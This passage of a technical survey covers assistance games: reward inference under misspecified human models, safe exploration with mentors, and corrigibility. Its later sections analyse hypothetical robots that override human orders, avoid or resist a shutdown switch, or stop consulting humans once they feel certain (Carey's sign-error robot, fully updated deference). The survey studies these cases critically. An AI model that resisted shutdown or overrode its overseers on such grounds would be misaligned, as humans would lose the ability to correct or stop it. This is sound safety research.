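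Serving the wrong drink in this example lowers H's reward by only 0.01. The distance makes the mistake look worse than it is because it doesn't account for the strength of a preference. But R may not know whether H has a weak preference or is just careless. If the values were 1 and 0 and β were 0.01, H would choose with the same probabilities, and the wrong drink would lower H's reward by 1.

### When the error stays proportionate

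Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too start with a worst case. They prove that when actions are continuous, a human can behave almost exactly as R expects and still mislead R almost completely about the reward.

In one example, H picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn the most if θ is near 0, and high numbers if θ is near 1. H is Boltzmann-rational, as R assumes, except that when θ is below 0.001, H is a billion times more likely than expected to pick a number in one tiny range. If that range is near 1 and a trillionth wide, H still picks from it less than once in a thousand tries, so R's model is nearly right. But if R's only observation comes from that range, R infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0.

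Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because H's quirk has to match the data R happens to see. They prove that the error stays limited if the behaviour is *strongly log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of any action's probability, plotted against θ, always bends downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as θ increases, it cannot become more likely again. The sudden jump at θ = 0.001 violates this condition.

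If both H's behaviour and R's model satisfy it, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

D measures how badly R's predictions approximate H's actual action probabilities, averaged over the states H visits. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error.

For some biases, Hong and colleagues also bound D itself. If R is wrong only about H's discount factor, D is at most proportional to the size of the mistake. This bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3, but D would be at most 1.4 even if R thought H chose completely at random.

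Their experimental results are more encouraging than this figure. In three small grid worlds, they simulated people who cared too little about later rewards or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They then simulated players who had not finished learning *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In each case, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as R's model got worse.

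The researchers also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a program to imitate them. The people often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-optimal play could misjudge where they were trying to land. R's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as its model of the human was made more like the imitation program.

In all these experiments, R had to estimate a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad, which leaves little room for different rewards to explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate also object to the theory because it assumes that only one reward function fits the data best and measures error by the distance between parameters. By that measure, r and 2r can be far apart even though they express the same preferences, while a very small reward function is close to its own negative.

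The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different situations. Hong and colleagues' results apply to a robot choosing among a few well-understood possibilities, such as the recipes in a cooking game, while Skalse and Abate's are a warning about robots that try to infer arbitrary preferences. Even under Hong and colleagues' conditions, a better behaviour model lowers the upper limit on the error but may not reduce the error itself. In Milli and Dragan's study, for example, a better predictor of teachers' actions was no better at inferring the reward.

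### Watching a learner

A robot that mistakes a learner for an expert can end up with a less accurate belief about the rewards than it had before it started watching. Chan and colleagues found this when they let R see five choices by each kind of learner. The table compares R's scores in that test with those of a robot that had the correct model. Each score is the logarithm of the probability density that the robot gave to the true average rewards. It starts at 0 because the robot initially considered every average between 0 and 1 equally likely.

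| Learner | Score if R assumes the correct model | Score if R assumes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

A score of −0.23 means the density is about 21% lower than at the start. Part of the difficulty remains even when the robot has the correct model, because five choices by a Thompson-sampling or upper-credible-limit learner reveal almost nothing about the rewards. By contrast, a real expert's choices produced a score of 1.55.

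More accurate inference does not always lead to more useful help. With the expert model, R's inferences were worst for the upper-credible-limit learner, yet the robot trained for ε-optimal humans helped only this learner. R's inferences were best for the Gittins-index learner, which that robot harmed. The comparison is imperfect, because the helping robot was a separately trained neural network that watched for up to 50 rounds. But the network only had to choose good arms, whereas the inference test scored R's beliefs about all four.

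### What a successful learner reveals

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much R can find out by watching a learner for a long time. R sees H's actions but not the rewards, and makes a new estimate of the rewards each round.

Suppose the human H is a no-regret learner, meaning that H's average regret per round tends to zero. If H has four actions and always takes the first, H has no regret whether all four are worth 1/4 or the first is worth 1 and the others 0. The robot R sees the same behaviour in both cases, so its estimate of the reward must be wrong in at least one of them. These two reward functions are about 0.87 apart, so in one of the two cases R's error averages at least 0.43 a round, however long it watches.

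R can still learn what to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have R estimate that H's last action is worth 1 and every other action 0, so R repeats H's last action. R's total regret is at most 1 more than H's, because R has to guess in the first round. If there are several states, R repeats H's last action in each state, and the extra regret is at most 1 per state. R's average regret therefore tends to zero, as H's does.

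A no-regret learner reveals the preferred action in each state, but may reveal nothing about the other actions. R also does no better than H in the long run, and H must already be a successful learner, which rules out the greedy learner who abandons a good arm after one unlucky pull.

### What mistakes add

H's mistakes can reveal the rest of the reward function if R knows how they depend on the rewards. The second learner that Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider applies the Boltzmann rule to estimated rewards that become more accurate over time. R counts how often H takes each action and reverses the rule:

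estimated value of a − estimated value of b = (1 ÷ β) × ln(frequency of a ÷ frequency of b)

If H takes one action 73% of the time and another 27%, and β = 1, R estimates that the first is worth about 1 more than the second. The frequencies determine only the difference between the rewards, so R also has to assume a fixed total to work out each reward.

After R has seen t of H's actions in a game of T rounds with N possible actions, its largest error for any action is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

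(2 ÷ βκ) × √(2 ln(2NT/δ) ÷ t) + f(t) ÷ κt

The first term covers chance variation in H's choices. The second covers H's errors, which add up to at most f(t) over t rounds. κ is the probability of H's rarest action, or its observed frequency if that is lower. If f(t) grows like √t and κ does not approach zero, both terms shrink towards zero.

The bound becomes much weaker when H rarely makes mistakes. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, R has seen 10,000 choices, f(t) = √t and δ = 0.05. At β = 1, the bound is about 0.4. At β = 5, H takes the worse action only 0.7% of the time, and the bound is about 4.6, which is useless when the rewards differ by 1.

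In practice, R could do much better than this. If H already knew the rewards, the standard error of R's estimate of the difference would be about 0.02 at either value of β. But at β = 10, H would take the worse action about once in 22,000 rounds. R would probably not see H take that action in 10,000 rounds, so it could not tell how bad the action was.

These estimates also depend on the Boltzmann rule being right, as the example of coffee, tea and water showed. They require R to know β too, but if R is wrong only about β, it still ranks the actions correctly.

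A Boltzmann learner never stops making mistakes, so R should not copy the last action. If R instead picks the action with the highest estimate, its loss in that round is at most twice its largest estimation error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that R can also learn to predict a Boltzmann learner's choices at a rate that does not depend on κ.

### Choosing well without knowing the whole reward

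R often needs to know only which action is best, and this is much easier to learn than the whole reward function. It needs to know more when H's favourite is unavailable, when it has to weigh a risk, or when it faces a choice that H has never made. The five views differ in how much R must infer.

The explore-and-copy robot needs to infer the least. The consistency theorem guarantees only that it will find the best arm, so it may have no basis for choosing another if that arm becomes unavailable. Even this robot relies on the normative assumption that H favours the arm with the best record, so it would settle on the worst arm if H were anti-rational.

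A literal robot that uses the Boltzmann model is partly protected against error because it can find the best actions for anyone who takes them most often. But the theorem does not cover a teacher who gives up some immediate reward to guide the robot, as in the office-supply game.

If H teaches deliberately, R may only have to tell a few goals apart. For example, R can learn that H wants soup without learning how much H dislikes salad. This is easier, but R has to know what H's signals mean. The red and blue buttons have the same ambiguity as the coffee, because H's presses fit either convention if R also reverses the goal.

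A code shared by the human and the robot can reveal much more, including the values of the bad arms. But a robot that reads the code backwards accepts the reverse of the true explanation.

A robot that prepares for many kinds of human has to infer the behaviour model and the reward together, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it, and the normative assumptions have to come from its prior over kinds of people. Suppose R initially thinks that H is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and that, whichever H prefers, there is a 90% chance that H always picks it and a 10% chance that H always picks the other. After seeing H pick coffee once, R is 90% sure that H prefers coffee, and it will still be 90% sure after seeing H pick coffee a thousand times.

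## Whether exploration is acceptable when mistakes are permanent

Watching the human does not always reveal the best option, so the robot may have to try some options itself. Such a trial can do permanent harm, unlike a pull in an ordinary bandit problem.

Suppose a machine has two arms. Arm A gives an average reward of 0.5 and arm B gives 0.3. Each pull of B also has a 0.1% chance of breaking the machine for good, after which neither arm gives any reward. The probability that the machine still works after n pulls of B is 0.999ⁿ. After 1,000 pulls that is 37%, so the chance of a breakdown is about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the number of pulls grows.

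The explore-and-copy robot never stops exploring, so it will eventually break the machine. How soon depends on the schedule, and an outcome that is only guaranteed eventually, good or bad, can be too far off to matter. If R follows the perfect-square schedule, its 1,000th exploratory pull of B comes in round 4,000,000. If it explores in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, that pull comes in a round whose number has 602 digits.

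Exploring less often only delays the breakdown, but making each trial safer can prevent it. If the first trial had a 1/4 chance of breaking the machine, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on, the machine would survive an endless series of trials with probability 1/2. The consistency theorem does not provide this protection, because it assumes that an arm's odds are the same on every pull.

### Optimal inside a trap

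*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small worlds to show that no algorithm can avoid every trap. In the first world, action a earns a reward of 1 in every round, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess.

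Researchers have usually avoided this problem by assuming that there are no traps, resetting the agent at intervals, or measuring regret from the agent's current state. Under the last approach, an agent in a trap has no regret, because no other policy could do better from there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this lenient standard is dangerous to aim for. An agent's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its value approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. For a *weakly asymptotically optimal* agent, the gap only has to approach zero on average over time.

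The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach 1, so near-perfect rewards never last forever. Then for any event, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, either make it happen or reach a point where it is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or in a state where it can't be destroyed, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

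The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only nine times and never again, although it has endless opportunities.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the tenth try, after which every reward is perfect forever. The agent never makes the tenth try, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way.
3. In the second world, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the definition, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often.
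4. If one of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero.

A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, except that destruction may remain accessible at a frequency that falls towards zero.

The agent has to keep checking whether the next jump off a roof leads to paradise because it is required to succeed in every computable environment. An agent that weighs the odds does not have to. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns 1/2, while another earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, if that time ever comes. A Bayesian agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the action still earns 0 at time 100,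 the agent is 99% sure that it will never earn anything. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

This agent is not asymptotically optimal, because it might be missing a reward that has since become available. Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable, which seems right.

The word "incapacitated" is more open to question. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would apply it to a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to make its destruction impossible. That is often true, but a guardrail prevents falls while barely restricting the walker. The theorem also sets no time limit, so although it is a good reason to reject asymptotic optimality as a definition of safety, it is a poor guide to how much danger a particular robot will be in this year.

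### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can avoid testing unknown actions itself if someone else knows what to do. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by doing so. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently believes is best. They prove that the probability of handing over control tends to zero, and that Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

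One experiment placed Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Mentee explores safely, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

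Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that weakness with an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across those models. The agent is likely to ask the mentor when the mentor's way of acting seems much better than this plan, and it always asks when every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

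The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Consider a model that matches the real world exactly until event E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. If β is high enough to keep the model in the set, any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks. Let w be the prior probability of the model. The agent then never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

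1 − (1 − β) ÷ w

The method is attractive because the designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, but the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action could raise the agent's belief in the true model, and therefore w.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking tends to zero, but they give no rate for either. The agent's models must include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and computing with such a large set of models is infeasible in general. Above all, the mentor must avoid the catastrophe, because the theorem gives no further guarantee about E if the mentor causes it.

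In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent with several mentors yields to one whenever its estimate of the best value still attainable falls too low, and it explores by following a mentor for a stretch. The agent is guaranteed to be competitive with its best mentor from all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps, or roughly 10,000 in a million if constants are ignored. This guarantee also measures performance from the agent's current situation, so it cannot by itself rule out that the agent has already fallen into a trap.

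### How many requests are enough

Kosoy's delegative agent has an explicit limit on requests to the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and the advisor. At intervals it randomly picks a hypothesis, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the advisor act.

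The check works because every hypothesis describes an advisor who meets two conditions:

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- In every state, the advisor takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

The first condition makes the advisor's actions safe to copy, and the second ensures that the agent can find the best ones. The agent can therefore approach the optimum even if the advisor rarely acts optimally. There remains a small risk that the agent will drop the true hypothesis, because it drops hypotheses once they become improbable.

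With discount factor γ, the agent plans over a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of requests grows as its fourth root. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds suggests a regret of 1,000 and ten requests. But with ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound has a factor of at least 75, even if an unspecified constant in the theorem is only 1. The bound is then uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 30 million rounds.

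All these agents see their rewards, unlike R in an assistive bandit. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that learns only from what a mentor does when asked. They treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole game. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

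They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d from the present one, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L × d, for some constant L. They prove that under this assumption alone, an agent whose share of rounds spent asking the mentor tends to zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

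This proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two actions, and the wrong action carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

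The problem becomes solvable if we assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent follows a policy learned from the mentor's earlier answers and keeps asking for help in two ways. It asks at random times to improve the policy, and it asks whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor, when consulted, took the action the agent is considering. The random requests keep mistakes rare, and the distance-based requests limit the harm each mistake can do. Together they make total regret tend to zero as the game gets longer, because an agent that expects a longer game sets a stricter limit on distance and asks more questions overall.

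Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that must earn a high reward as well as survive. They compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so falling into a trap counts in full. If n numbers describe each situation, both regret and requests grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the requests in a million rounds would be:

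| Numbers describing a situation | Requests | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |

A useful description of a household would need far more than ten numbers, so a person would have to answer in most rounds of any realistic game. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of requests.

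### When nobody can say what is safe

An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let an agent choose in each round between abstaining, for a reward of 0, and following an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Following the policy earns at most 1 but could lose any amount, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from a familiar situation.

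This last assumption limits how low the reward from a trial can be. If the policy earns 0.5 in the familiar situation and L is 0.1, the reward is at least 0 within a distance of 5 and at least −1.5 at a distance of 20. The agent can therefore test the policy in moderately unfamiliar situations and abstain in very unfamiliar ones. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average regret tends to zero if situations are drawn from one fixed distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent then has no situation in which it can safely start learning.

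Their agent sees the reward whenever it acts, and abstaining is always safe. In an assistance game, both assumptions may be false. When R abstains, H acts instead, and a person who doesn't know which actions are dangerous may cause the damage themselves.

### Asking someone who is still learning

In a variant of the two-arm example, B's average reward is 0.8, and each pull of B still has a 0.1% chance of breaking the machine. H, a greedy learner who has never seen it break, prefers B. This preference is correct only in games of up to about 1,000 rounds. H can easily miss this risk, since 61% of people who have pulled B 500 times will have had no breakdown.

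A robot that asks this person for help will learn to pull B. The guarantees that compare the agent with its mentor still hold, but they no longer ensure safety. A mentor who pulls B every time has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, and Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. They recommend avoiding any application for which no mentor is almost always safe.

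Kosoy's guarantee fails completely, because it requires an advisor who never enters a trap. The failure is also hard to detect, because all the agent's hypotheses imply that the advisor's actions are safe. When H pulls B, the agent takes this as proof that B is safe and then pulls B without asking. Asking H for more advice would only lead to the same error.

The pessimistic agent has a similar weakness. Once H has pulled B without harm, pulling B has a precedent, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent will avoid it. A learner who tries things out will set many such precedents, including some where the action was harmless only by luck.

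Learning causes a second problem, because a learner's answers change. The table shows which agents allow for this.

| Agent | May the mentor's choices depend on past events? | Does the agent see rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Yes | Yes |
| Pessimistic agent | Yes | Yes |
| Delegative agent | No, only on the current state | Yes |
| Both ask-for-help agents | No, only on the current state | No |

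An ask-for-help agent never discards the answers it receives in unfamiliar situations. If H approves of something on the first day and learns on the second that this was a mistake, the agent still treats similar situations as familiar because of the first answer, and may not ask again. An engineer could include H's experience in the description of the situation, but describing a situation with more numbers leads to more requests for help. Mentee and the pessimistic agent can represent a human who learns, but they need to see the rewards. None of the four rows fits an assistive bandit with a learning human.

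The prospects are better if H is learning only about tastes. Someone who doesn't know whether they prefer coffee or tea usually knows not to drink bleach, so they can be a safe mentor without knowing θ. If they occasionally choose at random among the safe drinks, they also meet Kosoy's second condition, which a purely greedy learner may not. The theorem still doesn't cover their changing answers, but the most dangerous failure, the robot copying a ruinous action, no longer arises.

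R could propose an exploratory action and let H veto it, but Cohen and colleagues point out that people may not recognise a complicated plan as dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. It is safer for R to see what H would do. If H is still learning, though, this protection weakens whenever H tries something new.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents let a child explore but try to arrange the surroundings so that the child may get hurt but not permanently harmed. An engineer could do the same for a robot and a learning human by removing arm B before play begins, although someone would first have to know about B. The consistency theorem would then apply to the remaining arms.

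## Whether a robot with a wrong model still accepts correction

If a robot R is about to make a permanent mistake, the human H it works for can try to switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Supporters of assistance games argue that a robot that is unsure what H wants has an incentive to let H stop it. Researchers call a robot *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The main argument that assistance games produce corrigible robots is a short theorem, which assumes that R's model of H is right.

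### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. R is considering an action that is worth U to H. H knows U, but R has only a probability distribution over it. R can do one of three things:

- Act at once without consulting H, for a payoff of U.
- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- Tell H what it plans to do and wait. H then either lets R act, for U, or switches R off, for 0.

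A rational H lets R act only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the most R can earn without consulting H. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if R thinks U could be either positive or negative. H presses the switch only when the action would do harm, so R loses nothing by leaving the switch enabled.

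R gains from waiting only because H's decision depends on U. It would gain nothing if it expected the switch to go off at random, or if it were already certain of U. When R is certain of U, it is indifferent about consulting a rational H and prefers not to consult anyone who might make the wrong decision.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, so acting at once is worth 4 on average. With a rational H, waiting is worth 7. If H makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

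0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

R should therefore wait only if e is below 0.3. The table shows what happens when R's estimate of e is right and when it is wrong.

| True e | R's estimate of e | What R does | Average payoff | Chance that R does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Waits | 6 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Acts at once | 4 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Waits | 3 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Acts at once | 4 | 30% |

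In this example, underrating H lowers utility by 2, and overrating H lowers it by 1. Even a very inaccurate estimate loses nothing if it is on the correct side of 0.3. Overrating H also makes harm less likely, because even a careless H blocks more than half of the bad actions. But 28% of all proposals are good ones that H blocks by mistake. If the harm might be permanent, or worse than R thinks, it is safer to trust H too much than too little.

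R can also be wrong about the action. If the action is good with probability p > 1/2, waiting is better only if e < 1 − p, meaning that H is less likely to be wrong than R is. If R mistakenly raises p from 0.7 to 0.95, it will stop deferring to anyone who errs more than 5% of the time, even if its estimate of e is perfect.

Sometimes R is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also analyse a Boltzmann-rational H. If R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting, compared with R's best alternative, is

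Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that H lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. P(correction) is the probability that H overrules R's best guess. The first term is what R gains because H's decision carries information about U, and this gain grows with R's uncertainty. The second term is what R would lose if H overruled it at random.

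An engineer could make R more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but R would then be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average payoff was highest when R's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced the payoff more when R had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that R must be uncertain about H's preferences to leave its switch alone when H is not fully rational.

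### Orders that the robot cannot explain

The off-switch game takes R's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn about θ from H's orders. In each round, H orders an action and R decides whether to obey.

A robot that always obeys gets exactly the reward that H's orders produce, so R can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot, which acts on its average estimate of θ, never does worse on average than an obedient one. The optimal robot obeys every order only if H is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for H.

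This assumes R knows which features of the world H might care about. Suppose R thinks H cares only about speed, and three routes have speeds of 1, 2 and 3. H orders the middle one because it is quiet. R can explain an order for the fastest or slowest route, but no preference about speed would make the middle route better than both others. R therefore never takes it, however often H repeats the order.

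Hadfield-Menell states the general result that a robot whose preference model omits something H cares about can keep choosing suboptimal actions indefinitely. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still learned to improve on H's orders. An engineer who is unsure what H cares about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

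They also find that a robot can be more robust than the optimal one if it ignores its prior and uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes H's orders most probable. If H is Boltzmann-rational, a mistake about β has no effect on what this robot does, because the mistake rescales the estimate without changing which action looks best. The optimal robot is sensitive to β because it uses β to weigh H's orders against its prior.

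The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys H's first order whenever some value of θ could explain it. R can use this to detect missing features. It obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order separately, whether any θ would explain it. If too many orders have no explanation, R obeys from then on. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. In the example of the three routes, the robot can't explain the order for the middle route, so it would fail this test and go on obeying.

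### A sign error

The off-switch theorem protects H when R is uncertain about θ, but not when R is mistaken about something it has no doubts about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a robot that has a 10% chance of containing a programming error. R can take a risky path or a safe one, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
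| True value of the risky path | 2 | −50 |
| Its value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe path | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot has a plus sign where there should be a minus. It takes the risky path whatever H says, because it thinks that path is better for both values of θ. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The team can never earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever H does.

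Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. R treats the instruction as evidence about θ, but the faulty robot rates continuing above shutting down in either case, so H cannot persuade it to stop. R is uncertain about θ, as the theorem requires, but not about the part of its model that is wrong.

If an engineer instead hard-codes R to obey the shutdown instruction, H can order the safe path and then tell R to shut down if it takes the risky one. The team earns 1 when R works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if R can avoid the place where the instruction applies, a faulty R will do so, and the average becomes negative again.

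Carey then tries rewarding R for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts itself down, and H gets nothing. If the reward equals what R expects to get by continuing, R is almost indifferent, so its behaviour depends on trivial details, such as whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward or slightly raises it, for example by letting R reuse the switch's parts.

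The test for missing features can also fail. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever H orders the good one, the robot finds the order perfectly predictable, so it passes the trial period but then performs the bad one every time.

Any design can fail if its code is wrong, so these examples do not refute assistance games in general. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, and here the switch works only if the reward function is right. Carey recommends adding a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work despite large errors elsewhere, and giving the robot some incentive to keep it. Carey thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but does not construct such a game.

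### More rounds and costly questions

R may resist shutdown even without a programming error. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes three assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time.

In the first variation, the game lasts 100 rounds. R proposes an action and H tells it to shut down. R correctly infers that the action is harmful, but it has 99 rounds left in which another action might be useful. It therefore does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes something else in the next. This is better for H than shutting down, but it disobeys the instruction. Letting H answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. If a rational H still chooses "shut down", R can infer that no other action is worth proposing.

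Second, they let H make mistakes. In a long game R proposes whole plans, and people judge a complicated plan less reliably than a single action, so R has more reason to overrule them. R could instead ask about one small action at a time, but a reader of the post objected that small actions can also be hard to judge, since few people could say whether a robot should send a particular bit over the internet.

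Third, questions take up H's time. In the earlier example, with e = 0.1, waiting is worth 2 more than acting, so R should act without asking if a question lowers H's utility by more than 2. Most people would want this, because a robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be nearly useless.

Freedman and Gleave point out that their robots fail mildly, usually by pausing or looking for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that H has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. This is reasonable for robots whose model is roughly right, but Carey's faulty robot does exactly what H told it not to do.

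### A robot that has finished learning

Deference depends on R having something to learn from H, so it may end once R has learned enough. Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or bad, H judges it correctly 90% of the time, and each judgement is independent. After H has approved it twice, R is 98.8% sure that it is good. R is then less likely to be wrong than H, and it stops asking because it would still be 90% sure that the action is good even if H objected the third time.

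R is right to do this if its model of H is accurate. But suppose H is a learner who guessed the first time, repeated the guess the second time, and has only since found out what the action does. The two approvals give R no information, so the action still has a 50% chance of being bad. With payoffs of 10 and −10, acting is worth 0, while waiting for H's third judgement would be worth 5. Because R mistakes H for an expert, it stops consulting H just when H's judgement has become informative.

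Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects more generally that a robot may resist shutdown even while it is uncertain about its reward function. Suppose R considers three possible reward functions and starts to act on the first. H reaches for the switch, so R concludes that the second or the third must be right. If a compromise between those two would score 50 and H acting alone would score 60, R prefers shutdown to the compromise. But R could also avoid shutdown, study H until it knows which function is right, and then act on it. If that would score 95, R will resist the switch. If R can foresee the outcome of its learning, it may resist from the beginning.

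Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, H's decision is R's only source of information about U. If R had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further and conjectures, without proof, that AI agents usually have settled goals, in which case the theorem would rarely apply.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints a reply by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach. Russell makes three main points:

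- R should start with a weak prior that rules out no plausible reward function. It could become certain of a terrible one only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero.
- Continuing to observe is itself an action. If it is sure to be harmless, it is no cause for concern, and if it might not be, R has a reason to ask H first.
- R does not need to be exactly right. If its final reward function gives H 99.9% of the possible value, H will probably still be far better off than without R.

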